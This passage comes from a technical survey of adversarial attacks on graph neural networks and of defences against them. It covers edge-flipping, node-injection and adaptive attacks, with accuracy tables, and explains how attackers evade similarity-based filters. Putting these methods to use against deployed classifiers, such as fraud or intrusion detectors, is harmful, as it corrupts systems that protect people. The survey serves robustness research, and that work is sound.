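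On ogbn-products, the obstacle was the victim model's memory use. Training a three-layer GCN alone takes almost 30 GB, and the attack fitted on a 32 GB card only because the program discarded intermediate results and recomputed them later. To attack larger graphs, the researchers targeted single nodes in PPRGo, a GNN that takes one weighted average over the few nodes most relevant to the target. The weights come from personalised PageRank, which measures how often a random walk that keeps restarting at the target visits each node. Changing the target's own edges alters only one row of the adjacency matrix, so a standard formula can update the weights without recomputing them for the whole graph.

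This attack worked on ogbn-papers100M, a graph of 111 million papers, in less than 3 GB of memory. With a budget of a tenth of the target's links, it changed the prediction for about 90% of the 40 targets. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) adapts PR-BCD to graphs with several edges between the same two nodes, again because PGD needs too much memory.

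However, gradients may not be the best way to choose which edges to change. *EvA* instead uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly alters the most damaging sets of edge changes found so far. It outperformed PR-BCD by a wide margin and also works for goals that are hard to express as a smooth loss.

### SGA: a small graph around one target

A targeted attack can ignore most of the graph outside the target's two-hop neighbourhood. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact in its simplified gradient-based attack (SGA). SGA trains the same linear surrogate as Nettack and extracts that neighbourhood as a subgraph. The subgraph contains edges to delete but few useful nodes to link to, so SGA takes candidates from the target's next most likely class under the surrogate. It adds the Δ candidates whose potential edges to the target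 have the largest gradients. SGA then flips the edge with the highest score, updates the subgraph and repeats until the budget runs out.

The surrogate is often so confident that its probabilities round to 0 and 1, which makes the gradient vanish. To prevent this, Li and colleagues divide the raw scores by 5 before the softmax. Their loss is a difference of log-probabilities, which equals a difference of raw scores, so in exact arithmetic the division would not change the ranking of edges. It can therefore help only by preventing rounding errors.

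On PubMed, SGA took 0.02 seconds per target, while Nettack took 39.5 seconds. Each attack made as many changes as the target had links. A retrained GCN then classified 2.0% of 1,000 targets correctly after SGA and 3.4% after Nettack, down from 86.5% before the attacks. On a graph of 232,965 Reddit posts, where Nettack was too slow to run, SGA took 12 seconds and lowered accuracy on the targets from 93.6% to 5.4%. SGA was slower on this graph because the average post has about 100 links, which makes two-hop neighbourhoods large.

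Restricting SGA to a subgraph may make it less effective. Geisler and colleagues compared it with PR-BCD on single nodes in ogbn-arxiv, with a budget of a quarter of the target's links. As an evasion attack on a GCN, PR-BCD succeeded for 92% of targets and SGA for 58%. They suspect the subgraph restriction caused the gap, but PR-BCD also had the advantage of attacking the real model instead of a surrogate. When the victim was a linear model like SGA's surrogate, the gap narrowed to 91% against 83%, so the surrogate probably explains most of the original gap.

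### Poisoning and evasion under one budget

An attacker who can edit a graph before training can often edit it afterwards too. In *Poisoning × Evasion*, Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann (2023) studied an attacker who does both, splitting a budget of 5% of the edges equally between the two attacks. In the sequential version, the attacker poisons the graph with PR-BCD, lets the owner train the model, and then runs an evasion attack on the poisoned graph. In the joint version, each poisoning step also simulates the later evasion attack, so that the poisoned model is easier to evade.

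The table gives accuracy in percent. Each single attack had the whole budget, and the last column shows the better of the two combined versions.

| Model and graph | No attack | Evasion | Poisoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 78 | 41 | 46 | 35 |
| GCN, Citeseer | 68 | 41 | 40 | 38 |
| GCN, PubMed | 78 | 41 | 12 | 3 |
| Graph attention network, Cora | 69 | 22 | 48 | 29 |
| GCN, Cora, test nodes added after training | 75 | 42 | 68 | 30 |

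The PubMed result is far below the 33% that random guessing would give, so the model must have learned to associate features with the wrong classes. The set-up made this easy because only 60 papers had labels. Changing 5% of PubMed's edges means about 2,200 changes, or 37 for each labelled paper, while the average paper has 4.5 links.

The set-up also made evasion easier, because the test set contained only 10% of the nodes. On PubMed, this gave the attacker more than one change per test paper, and accuracy fell to 41%. When Geisler and colleagues spread the same 5% over nearly all of PubMed's papers, accuracy stayed at 68.6%. Erdogan and colleagues varied the size of the test set and confirmed that evasion becomes much harder as the test set grows, while poisoning is less affected.

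The combined attack beat poisoning in every test, but it did not always beat evasion. On Cora, the graph attention network kept 29% accuracy under the combined attack and 22% under evasion alone, so splitting the changes equally between the two attacks can waste some of them. The joint version was not clearly better than the sequential one. Their results were often within one standard error of each other, and simulating the evasion attack for more steps did not help. An attacker therefore gets most of the benefit by running the two attacks one after the other.

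## Defences that distrust edges between unlike nodes, and attacks adapted to them

Nettack and Metattack mostly add edges between nodes of different classes, which usually have different features too. Several popular defences exploit this pattern by removing or weakening edges between dissimilar nodes. They did well against the attacks of their time, which were not designed to evade them. Later attacks tailored to each defence removed most of the benefit.

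### Cleaning the graph before training

*Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* introduced GCN-Jaccard, the simplest of these defences. It measures how similar two papers are by the Jaccard similarity of their words,

J(u, v) = M₁₁ / (M₁₁ + M₁₀ + M₀₁)

where M₁₁ is the number of words that appear in both papers, and M₁₀ and M₀₁ are the numbers that appear in only one of them. In one example, Nettack attacked a Cora-ML paper with three links. It removed a link to a paper with a similarity of 0.113 and added links to two papers that shared no words with the target. A similarity of 0.113 is not especially low for a real link, since two papers of 20 words each that share four words score only 4/36 = 0.11.

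GCN-Jaccard computes the Jaccard similarity J between the features of the two nodes on each edge, deletes the edges with J ≤ ε, and trains an ordinary GCN on the rest. The threshold ε has to be low, or the defence would also delete many legitimate edges.

GCN-SVD ignores the features and looks only at the pattern of links. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the adjacency matrix into a sum of simple matrices, each with a singular value that gives its size. The defence keeps the r largest and trains a GCN on the result:

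A ≈ Aᵣ = Uᵣ Σᵣ Vᵣᵀ

*DefenseVGAE* (2020) explains that GCN-SVD works against Nettack because Nettack's changes mainly affect the small singular values. For example, ten nodes that all link to each other produce a singular value of 9, while a link between two otherwise isolated nodes produces values of only 1. If r is small, the isolated link disappears from Aᵣ whether it is genuine or false, and *DefenseVGAE* reports that GCN-SVD does not always do well on clean graphs.

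### Adjusting the edges during training

A model can also learn how much weight to give each edge. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* reports a small experiment in which Nettack made a GCN misclassify a paper with 99.8% confidence. With trainable edge weights, the GCN classified the paper correctly with 91.2% confidence.

ProGNN develops this idea. It starts with a copy S of the adjacency matrix and trains S together with the GCN's weights, to minimise

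L_train + β₁ ‖S − A‖² + (β₂/2) Σᵤᵥ Sᵤᵥ ‖xᵤ/√dᵤ − xᵥ/√dᵥ‖²

L_train is the usual training loss, and the β₁ term keeps S close to the observed graph. The β₂ term penalises each edge in proportion to how much the features x of its two nodes differ, after scaling by their degrees d. After each gradient step on S, the program also subtracts a small constant from every singular value and another from every entry, stopping at zero. This favours a graph with few edges and few large singular values. Jin and colleagues say they made these choices because attacks tend to make a graph less sparse, raise its rank and join nodes with different features.

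*Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020) introduced ProGNN, which cleans the graph and trains the GCN at the same time. With 5% of the edges changed on Cora, the paper reports 82.3% accuracy for ProGNN and 73.7% for a version that cleaned the graph before training the GCN. With 25% of the edges changed, combining the two steps no longer helped, as ProGNN reached 69.7% and the other version 70.6%.

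Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, proposed a defence that recalculates the edge weights in every layer. Let C(u, v) be the cosine similarity between the current representations of two linked nodes. GNNGuard gives the edge the weight

w(u, v) = C(u, v) / Σₖ C(u, k) if C(u, v) ≥ 0.1, and 0 otherwise

where the sum covers the neighbours that pass the threshold. Three neighbours with similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05 get weights of 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The program then adds a self-link, rescales the weights and blends them with those from the previous layer. In one of the original tests on Cora, influencer attacks reduced a GNN's accuracy from 82.6% to 41.0%. GNNGuard brought it back to 66.5%, compared with 52.0% for the Jaccard filter and 42.5% for the SVD method.

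### Soft Median

Geisler and colleagues' Soft Median replaces the average itself. It finds the median m of each feature over a node's neighbourhood, then takes an average in which neighbour u has a weight proportional to

exp( −‖hᵤ − m‖ / T )

Here hᵤ is the neighbour's representation, and the formula leaves out the edge's ordinary weight and a scaling factor for the number of features. A large T gives the ordinary mean, and a small T gives almost all the weight to the neighbours closest to the median.

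In the earlier example, the values in node v's neighbourhood, including its own, are 1, 1, 1 and −1. If an attacker links v to a node with the value −10, the mean falls to −1.6, but the Soft Median with T = 1 is 0.91. If the attacker instead adds three ordinary false edges, the Soft Median falls to −0.82 and misclassifies v, as the plain median does.

### The cost when honest neighbours differ

GCN-Jaccard, ProGNN and GNNGuard all assume that genuine neighbours are similar. In the earlier example, where every +1 node has only −1 neighbours and the reverse, an ordinary GNN can learn the pattern, but a similarity filter would delete every genuine edge and keep a false edge between two +1 nodes. The model would then do no better than an MLP, a network that uses only node features, and the attacker could still add edges. Fraud graphs can have a milder version of this problem, because a fraudster's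 links to legitimate accounts may be evidence of fraud.

Soft Median depends less on this assumption because it compares neighbours with each other. In the same graph, it would keep the −1 neighbours of a +1 node and give less weight to the node's own value. GCN-SVD does not require similar neighbours, since a regular pattern of links between two groups can also have low rank. Other models avoid the assumption by treating a node and its neighbours separately.

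Even on homophilous graphs, filters remove some useful edges. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2023) measured accuracy without any attack. On Cora-ML, a GCN reached 85.0%, GCN-Jaccard 83.7% and GNNGuard 83.1%. On Citeseer, GCN-Jaccard lost no accuracy relative to the GCN, while GNNGuard lost 2.4 points. *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) warns that defences which remove suspicious edges may damage structure that the model needs.

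### Building an attack for a particular defence

In 2022, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues surveyed 49 defences in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* and found that almost none had been tested against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Most papers used static attacks, which target an ordinary GCN and reuse the altered graph on the defended model. A static attack may waste its whole budget on edges that the defence deletes.

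The researchers chose seven defences before running any experiments, usually picking the most cited of each type. Five were GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD, ProGNN, GNNGuard and a version of Soft Median. The others were RGCN, which represents nodes as probability distributions and gives less weight to uncertain features, and GRAND, which trains on many copies of the graph with the features of randomly chosen nodes removed. The attacker knew everything about the model and the data. To make the test fair, the researchers also tuned the defences' settings for robustness.

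Breaking GCN-Jaccard took about half an hour. The attacker only has to avoid edges that the filter would delete, and Zhan and Pei had already built a similar rule into their attack in 2021. On average, the edges that got past the filter were no more likely to join nodes of the same class than edges chosen to attack an ordinary GCN, evidently because papers on different topics can still share a few words. Attackers can also add new nodes that pass the filter. The injection attack in *GANI* (2022) did this and reduced GCN-Jaccard's accuracy on Cora from 83.6% to 78.4%.

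GCN-SVD took three days and is a better example of the work involved. Nettack spends its budget on edges that the approximation removes, and gradients through the SVD are too unstable to use directly. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore replaced the approximation during the attack with a simpler formula. If δA is the matrix of changes, they used

(A + δA)ᵣ ≈ Aᵣ + δA ∘ W, with Wᵤᵥ = (Pᵤᵤ + Pᵥᵥ)/2

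where ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. P is the sum of vₖvₖᵀ over the r main eigenvectors vₖ of the clean graph, so Pᵤᵤ measures how strongly those eigenvectors represent node u. The weight W estimates how much of a new edge will survive.

Suppose a hub has 100 neighbours that have no other links, and the defender keeps r = 2. Pᵤᵤ is 1 for the hub and 0 for any node outside this group. A new edge from an outside node to the hub gets a weight of 0.5, and a new edge between two outside nodes gets 0. This ranking is correct, because the actual approximation keeps the first edge and deletes the second.

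With these weights, even a simple attack that flips the edges with the steepest gradients all at once is effective. The researchers then tested the altered graph on the complete defence, with the real SVD. The strongest attacks linked nodes of very high degree and changed the large singular values that GCN-SVD preserves. Some effective attacks on the ordinary GCN also changed large singular values, so the pattern the defence relies on was partly a peculiarity of earlier attacks.

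The attack needed different adjustments for the other defences. GNNGuard's threshold hides the gradient of any edge below it, so the attack had to compute gradients as if the threshold were absent. It then added edges between nodes with very similar features and deleted more edges than usual. With ProGNN, changes found on one trained model often failed when the owner retrained from different random starting weights, so the attacker had to use several models at once.

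### How much protection remained

The tests used Citeseer and a graph that the paper calls Cora-ML, although its size again matches ordinary Cora. For each defence, Mujkanovic and colleagues kept the strongest attack at every budget. To summarise the global attacks, they measured the area between the accuracy curves of the defence and an MLP, up to the budget at which the two are equally accurate. Beyond that budget, the owner would do better to use the MLP, which ignores the graph. Adaptive attacks reduced the measured robustness by 40% on average across global and targeted attacks, and across both poisoning and evasion.

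Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN under global attacks, and most of the rest did about as well. GCN-SVD did worst. On Cora-ML, Mujkanovic and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 24% by poisoning 2.5% of the edges, and to 9% with an evasion attack on 5% of the edges. Random guessing among seven classes would give about 14%. GRAND and Soft Median kept some of their advantage, but less than their original papers had reported.

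Hou and colleagues later retested six of the seven defences, using PGD for evasion. The first three columns below give percentage accuracy over all test nodes in Cora-ML. The last column gives the share of individual targets still classified correctly when the attacker may change as many edges as the target has.

| Model | No attack | Static, 5% of edges | Adaptive, 5% of edges | Adaptive, single targets |
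|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 85.0 | 76.0 | 75.3 | 2.7 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 83.7 | 77.8 | 73.9 | 4.7 |
| GNNGuard | 83.1 | 79.9 | 74.6 | 14.0 |
| RGCN | 85.7 | 77.7 | 75.0 | 6.0 |
| GRAND | 86.1 | 80.2 | 76.2 | 7.3 |
| ProGNN | 85.6 | 77.8 | 76.5 | 4.0 |
| Soft Median | 85.0 | 81.8 | 78.6 | 46.7 |
| MLP | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 72.6 |

Every defence beat the GCN under the static attack. Under the adaptive attack, GCN-Jaccard, GNNGuard and RGCN did worse than it, although only GCN-Jaccard's deficit was clearly larger than the variation between runs. GNNGuard had the biggest reversal, from 3.9 points ahead of the GCN to 0.7 behind. Soft Median stayed 3.3 points ahead. In the targeted attack, every defence in the table did much worse than the MLP.

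Similarity filters can also be weak on larger graphs. Mujkanovic and colleagues built a version of GCN-Jaccard for ogbn-arxiv that uses cosine similarity. It gave some protection against a static attack but performed slightly worse than the GCN under an adaptive one.

They also published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A defence that fails on any of these graphs is not robust, but passing on all of them is only weak evidence of robustness. GCN-SVD would have passed part of the test if the collection had not included graphs altered by the attack designed for it.

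### RUNG: ignoring very different neighbours completely

Hou and colleagues argue that Soft Median breaks down at large budgets because the small effects of each false neighbour add up. Suppose a node's real neighbours have the values 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. Two false neighbours with the value −3 move the median from 1.0 to 0.8, and four move it to 0.6.

Their model, RUNG, gives neighbours beyond a certain distance no weight at all. It first computes a representation fᵤ⁽⁰⁾ of each node from its own features with an MLP. Each of the ten layers that follow then updates it by

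fᵤ ← ( Σᵥ Wᵤᵥ fᵥ/√(dᵤdᵥ) + λ fᵤ⁽⁰⁾ ) / ( Σᵥ Wᵤᵥ/dᵤ + λ )

Wᵤᵥ = max( 0, 1/yᵤᵥ − 1/γ )

where yᵤᵥ is the distance between the two nodes' current representations, scaled by degree, and λ sets how much the node's own features count. With γ = 2, a neighbour at distance 0.5 has a weight of 1.5, one at distance 1 has 0.5, and any neighbour at distance 2 or more has 0. In the example, the false neighbours would have no effect as long as the calculation starts near the honest values. If RUNG rejects all of a node's neighbours, only fᵤ⁽⁰⁾ remains, and the model behaves like an MLP.

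The next table gives accuracy in percent under adaptive attacks. The budget for single targets is a percentage of the target's links, and the other budgets are percentages of all edges.

| Graph and attack | GCN | Soft Median | RUNG | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, single targets, 100% | 2.7 | 46.7 | 70.7 | 72.6 |
| Cora-ML, single targets, 200% | 0.0 | 8.7 | 69.3 | 72.6 |
| Cora-ML, evasion, 20% | 60.9 | 69.5 | 71.8 | 65.0 |
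| Cora-ML, poisoning, 20% | 60.7 | 67.8 | 71.5 | 65.0 |
| Citeseer, evasion, 20% | 53.0 | 59.3 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| Citeseer, poisoning, 20% | 51.0 | 58.5 | 71.3 | 67.7 |

RUNG's main advantage is at large attack budgets. When an evasion attack changed 5% of the edges in Cora-ML, RUNG was only 0.3 points more accurate than Soft Median. The advantage at large budgets also held on ogbn-arxiv, where a PR-BCD attack on 10% of the edges left RUNG with 61.2% accuracy and Soft Median with 50.1%. In attacks on single nodes, RUNG did about as well as the MLP, which suggests that it protects these nodes mostly by ignoring their neighbours.

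The poisoning results are weaker evidence. RUNG did better on Citeseer under poisoning than under evasion, which suggests that the poisoning attack was not very strong. The attack used PGD, and Mujkanovic and colleagues found that poisoning attacks that differentiate through training almost always do better than those that reuse changes from an evasion attack. RUNG still assumes that genuine neighbours are similar, and Hou and colleagues tested it mainly on homophilous graphs.

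### Adversarial training

A model can also learn to resist attacks by training on them. In adversarial training, the program attacks the current model at every step and updates the weights on the altered graph. It tries to solve

min over θ of max over A′ of L_train(θ, A′)

where θ stands for the model's weights and A′ is any graph within the budget. This rule does not assume homophily. But an owner whose graph is already poisoned would be training on variations of the poisoned graph, which might even reinforce the attack. For this reason, among others, Mujkanovic and colleagues left adversarial training out of their study.

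Xu and colleagues reported early gains from adversarial training. Gosch and colleagues later found that most of these gains came from self-training, which uses labels predicted from the clean graph and so leaks information about the test nodes. Without self-training, adversarial training could make a GCN less robust.

They therefore repeated the experiments with test nodes that were absent during training. They also used a more flexible model, GPRGNN, which computes

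softmax( Σₖ γₖ Âᵏ H )

where H is the output of an MLP on each node's own features. Training sets the numbers γₖ, so the model can learn how much to rely on nodes k steps away, or give them negative weight. A GCN cannot adjust its averaging in this way.

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after an adaptive evasion attack. The budget is 25% of the links around the test nodes, and the attack may change at most half of any node's links, rounded down.

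| Graph | GCN | GPRGNN, ordinary training | GPRGNN, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 82.5 → 48.5 | 83.5 → 57.0 | 83.3 → 74.4 |
| PubMed | 77.4 → 52.8 | 78.8 → 54.0 | 80.5 → 74.7 |
| WikiCS | 74.6 → 35.4 | 72.8 → 49.7 | 73.3 → 62.8 |
| Squirrel | 42.0 → 15.8 | 40.0 → 28.4 | 37.8 → 33.8 |

Adversarial training improved robustness on all four graphs and had little effect on clean accuracy on three of them. On Squirrel, where neighbours mostly have different labels, the adversarially trained model's clean accuracy was four points below the GCN's, but its accuracy under attack was more than twice as high. Under the same attack on Citeseer, adversarially trained GPRGNN reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for Soft Median and 45.3% for the GCN.

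The limit per node makes this attack fairly mild, since the attacker cannot change the link of a node with only one link. Without the limit, GPRGNN fell to 69.0% on Cora-ML, still far above the GCN's 38.0%. But training against attacks without this limit can also make the model ignore the graph. On a small social network, Gosch and colleagues found that GPRGNN trained this way barely used the edges, whereas the edges still influenced the model when it was trained with the limit.

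Hou and colleagues combined adversarial training with RUNG. This raised RUNG's accuracy on Cora-ML from 71.8% to 77.3% with 20% of the edges changed. But they followed the method of Xu and colleagues, so some of this gain may come from information about the clean test nodes.

*Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) trains a detector of malicious network traffic on altered graphs. In one attack, infected computers open harmless connections to random machines to disguise their behaviour. For one botnet, this adversarial training raised the average share of malicious traffic detected from 2.7% to 92.6%. Because the added connections were random, the result does not show how the detector would perform against an attacker who chose connections to evade it.

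## Injecting new nodes instead of rewiring old ones

Most outsiders, like the seller of fake reviews mentioned earlier, can open new accounts more easily than they can change other people's links. *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that an attacker can change links between Facebook members only by breaking into their accounts or the company's database, or by getting the members to change the links themselves. *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Twitter and Weibo, where a new account can follow existing users or comment on the same posts. In a citation network, nobody can easily change the references of a published paper, but *TDGIA* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) notes that an attacker can publish fake papers.

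The fake node still needs edges, and the attacker cannot always create them alone. Anyone can follow an account, but a friendship needs the other person's consent. A one-sided link works only if the model passes information along it in both directions. A GCN on Cora does this because it ignores which paper cites which, so a fake paper can become paper P's neighbour just by citing it.

### What the attacker may choose

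Suppose the attacker adds m nodes to a graph of n nodes. The enlarged matrices are

A′ = [ A  E ; Eᵀ  O ],  X′ = [ X ; X_new ]

where a semicolon starts a new row of blocks. E has n rows and m columns and holds the edges between old and new nodes. O holds the edges among the new nodes, and X_new holds their features. A and X stay as they were, so the attacker chooses only E, O and X_new, usually within three limits:

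- The number of new nodes m is at most Δ.
- Each new node has at most b edges.
- Each feature entry stays within a fixed range, often from the smallest to the largest value in X.

In the earlier example, node v has an average of 0.5. An attacker who links it to existing nodes of the other class needs three false edges to change its prediction. If the feature range allows it, one injected node with the feature −3 is enough, because the average becomes (2 − 3)/5 = −0.2. If the range ends at −1, an injected node does no more harm than an existing one, and the attacker needs three injected nodes.

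The feature range therefore matters as much as the number of nodes. But a limit on each entry still permits an injected node that is more extreme than any real one, because real feature vectors have hundreds of entries and an attacker can push all of the injected node's entries to their limits at once.

A budget counted in nodes can also allow many edges. In a GCN, a new node whose only link goes to v gets a weight of 1/√(5·2) = 0.32 in v's first layer. If the new node has 100 links, its weight at v falls to 1/√(5·101) = 0.04, but it also reaches 99 other nodes. The attacker can choose between a strong effect on one target and a weak effect on many.

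### NIPA and AFGSM: two early poisoning attacks

Sun and colleagues' node injection poisoning attack (NIPA) aims to lower accuracy over all test nodes. It gives the injected nodes false labels, so it assumes that the owner will include them in the training set. Like RL-S2V, it uses reinforcement learning. At each step, it picks an injected node, a second node to link it to, and a new label for the first. With 10% new nodes in Cora-ML, these choices have about 6.1 million combinations, but NIPA makes the choices one at a time, which leaves about 3,400 options to compare. The reward is 1 if the step made a simulated classifier less accurate and −1 otherwise.

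Adding 10% new nodes, each with about as many links as an average paper, lowered a GCN's accuracy from 85.4% to 69.8% on Cora-ML and from 77.3% to 62.0% on Citeseer. Much of this drop did not require learning. On Cora-ML, fake nodes with random links and labels lowered accuracy to 75.6%, and fake nodes with learned links but random labels lowered it to 72.1%.

NIPA does not optimise the features of its fake nodes, but sets them to the graph's average features plus random noise. Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, blame this for its poor performance in evasion attacks, where the fake nodes have no labels to corrupt and the attack relies mainly on their features. NIPA is also too slow for large graphs.

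Wang and colleagues replaced the search with a formula. Their attack, AFGSM (approximate fast gradient sign method), has a single target and uses the same linear surrogate as Nettack. It simplifies further by ignoring how a new node changes the degrees of old ones. For node v, the divisor therefore stays at 4, and the average comes out as −0.25 instead of the true −0.2.

With this simplification and a given set of edges, the target's score is linear in the new node's features. The best features then follow directly from the surrogate's weights. If c₀ is the target's original class and c the strongest wrong class, word i helps the attacker whenever

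Wᵢ꜀ > Wᵢ꜀₀

Once the program has fixed the features, it computes the slope of the loss for each possible edge and selects the edges with the steepest slopes. It then injects the next node the same way.

A fake paper made up of every word that favours the wrong topic would be easy to spot. Wang and colleagues therefore gave each fake paper the average number of words and ruled out pairs of words that never occur together in a real paper. They could not use Nettack's condition on words, because it compares a new word with the words a paper already has, and a fake paper starts with none.

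As baselines for AFGSM, Wang and colleagues adapted older attacks to inject nodes. They allowed ten new nodes and 20 edges per target and retrained the model after each attack. With all ten nodes linked to the target from the start, Metattack reduced a GCN's accuracy on 50 Cora targets from 92.8% to 18.8%, and Nettack reduced it to 32.4%. Random new nodes reduced it only to 86.8%. A plain gradient attack reduced it to 29.2%, slightly better than Nettack, which is usually the stronger of the two. Wang and colleagues suspect that Nettack has too little to search through when the new nodes start with almost no edges. They report that AFGSM is about as strong as these adapted attacks and much faster. However, AFGSM works only with features that are 0 or 1, and Tao and colleagues add that it is hard to apply to GNNs other than the GCN.

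### TDGIA: vulnerable targets first, features second

NIPA and AFGSM assume that the owner retrains the model on the altered graph, but the KDD-CUP 2020 competition treated injection as an evasion attack, on a network of 659,574 papers. Competitors could add up to 500 nodes with at most 100 edges each, and had to make models they could not see misclassify papers from a test set of 50,000. Zou and colleagues designed TDGIA (topological defective graph injection attack) for the same task.

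They first proved that injection can affect any model whose predictions depend on the edges but not on how the nodes are numbered. The proof starts with two graphs that have the same features but different edges, and for which the model gives node i different predictions. A larger graph is then built that contains both, with only node i in common. The model's prediction for i in the larger graph can match at most one of the two earlier predictions, so adding the rest of the larger graph to the other small graph changes the prediction for i. The result covers nearly every GNN, but it does not limit how many nodes the attacker may need.

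TDGIA trains a surrogate, uses it to guess the labels of the targets, and then injects nodes in batches. For each batch, it first decides which targets to link to. If target v has degree dᵥ, its vulnerability is

λᵥ = k₁/√(dᵥ·b) + k₂/dᵥ

The first term is roughly the weight that a GCN gives to a new neighbour with b edges, and the second is the weight that neighbour would get in a plain average. With k₁ = 0.9, k₂ = 0.1 and b = 100, a target with three links scores 0.085 and one with 30 links scores 0.020. TDGIA multiplies this score by a factor that grows with the surrogate's current confidence in the target's label, so targets that the surrogate already misclassifies because of earlier batches rank lower.

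Next, the program optimises the features of the new nodes by minimising the average over all targets of

max(r + ln p, 0)²

where p is the surrogate's probability for the target's guessed label and r is a constant. The expression is zero once p falls below e^(−r), or 0.018 for r = 4, so the program stops working on targets that are already far on the wrong side. To keep a feature within its range, the program does not simply cut it off at the limit, because the slope there is zero and the feature could get stuck. It passes the feature through a sine function, which rises and falls smoothly between the two limits.

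The table gives weighted average accuracy in percent, with more weight on the most robust models. The average covers the 12 best defences from the competition for the first graph and seven GNNs for the other two.

| Graph | No attack | AFGSM | TDGIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDD-CUP (papers) | 68.6 | 64.7 | 60.5 |
| ogbn-arxiv (papers) | 71.3 | 67.0 | 58.5 |
| Reddit (posts) | 95.6 | 93.6 | 88.1 |

On the KDD-CUP graph, the best attack submitted to the competition lowered accuracy to 64.9%, and TDGIA did more than twice as much damage. An ordinary GCN was far more fragile, and most of the top attacks lowered its accuracy from 68.4% to below 35%. TDGIA's choice of targets nearly doubled its effect compared with spreading the edges evenly or at random.

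The 500 new nodes equal only 1% of the number of targets, but they can add about one false edge per target. On the KDD-CUP graph, Zou and colleagues allowed each new node 88 edges, for a total of 44,000. That limit is just low enough to escape defences that delete nodes with close to 100 edges. On ogbn-arxiv, the limit of 100 edges per node allowed 50,000 edges for 48,603 targets.

### One new node with one edge

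Tao and colleagues studied the smallest possible injection, a single node with a single edge, added after training. A user may notice suddenly gaining ten strange followers, but one more follower attracts little attention. To find out how much such an attack could achieve, the researchers began with a method called OPTI. It treats the new node's features and edge as free variables, runs the altered graph through a surrogate model, and adjusts the variables by gradient descent until the loss stops improving. OPTI is slow because it starts from scratch for every target.

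With one injected node and one edge per target, OPTI left 100% of the nodes misclassified on a Reddit graph, 98.6% on ogbn-products and 95.0% on Citeseer. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the best single edge to an existing node changed the prediction for 84.7% of Citeseer's nodes. The two Citeseer figures come from different models and measure slightly different things, but the gap fits the breakdown-point explanation, since an attacker who injects nodes can build an extreme neighbour instead of having to find one in the graph.

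Tao and colleagues then trained a neural network, G-NIA, to produce the attack directly. Its input includes the target, the target's class and the class a surrogate model is most likely to mistake it for. G-NIA generates the new node's features first and then uses them to choose the edge, because the best edge depends on which features the node will pass along it. After training, G-NIA is about 500 times faster than OPTI, and it left 99.9% of nodes misclassified on Reddit and 98.8% on ogbn-products. An injected node can also affect predictions for nodes other than its target. In an example from Reddit, one node with one edge changed the predictions for nine posts.

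### Injection compared with adding edges

*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) explains why injection is so strong against ordinary GNNs and why it fails against some simple defences. The explanation for its strength relies on converting attacks that add edges into injection attacks. Instead of adding an edge between target u and an existing node, an attacker could inject a new node, link it to both, and give it features that lead to exactly the same prediction for u.

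In the example, a new node with the feature −1 harms v exactly as much as an existing node with that feature, but the attacker can also lower the new node's feature to −3. Optimisation starts from the translated attack, so it can never make the attack weaker.

Theorem 1 in the paper makes this precise for a linear GNN with fixed weights. It assumes that no node is isolated, that both attackers use the best possible strategy, and that the budgets are small compared with the graph. Under these assumptions, for any budget of edge changes, an injection attack with an equal or smaller budget can do at least as much harm. Injection has this advantage partly because the two budgets count different things. A modification budget of ten allows ten changed edges, while an injection budget of ten allows ten new nodes, each with several edges and features of the attacker's choice.

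### Why a similarity filter stops optimised nodes

The attacker can choose an injected node's features freely, but optimising them makes the node less and less like its target. In an extended version of the example, each node has two features, and its score is the first minus the second. Node v has the features (2, 1), so its score is still 1, and its neighbours have the same scores as before. The attacker injects one node and moves its features step by step in the most harmful direction.

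| Features of the injected node | Its score | Cosine similarity to v | New average score at v |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| (0, 3) | −3 | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| (−1, 4) | −5 | 0.22 | −0.60 |
| (−2, 5) | −7 | 0.08 | −1.00 |

The attack in the last row is the strongest against an undefended model. But a filter such as GNNGuard, which cuts edges with a similarity below 0.1, deletes that attack's edge, and v's average returns to 0.5. The attack in the second row is weaker, but it passes the filter and still changes the prediction.

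To measure this effect without labels, which an attacker may not have, the paper defines node-centric homophily. It is the similarity between a node's own features and the combined features of its neighbours:

hᵤ = sim(rᵤ, Xᵤ), with rᵤ = Σⱼ Xⱼ/√(dⱼdᵤ)

where the sum runs over u's neighbours. On a clean graph, the values of hᵤ form a compact distribution. After an ordinary injection attack, a separate group of nodes appears far outside it, while an attack that adds edges shifts the distribution only slightly.

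Theorem 2 concerns a defence that deletes every edge whose similarity is no higher than the lowest in the clean graph. Under this defence, an injection attack that is converted from an edge-adding attack and then optimised does no more harm than the original attack. The theorem assumes a linear surrogate and idealised features that depend only on a node's class.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds because it relies on those idealised features. With C classes, any two nodes from different classes have a cosine similarity of exactly −1/(C − 1). If the clean graph contains even one edge between classes, the filter also deletes every added edge between classes, so both attacks fail equally. Added edges have an advantage only with real features, where existing papers on different topics can share enough words for an edge between them to pass the filter. In the paper's experiments, homophily-based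 defences stopped nearly all the damage from injection, but attacks that changed existing edges still had some effect.

### HAO: staying similar to the neighbours

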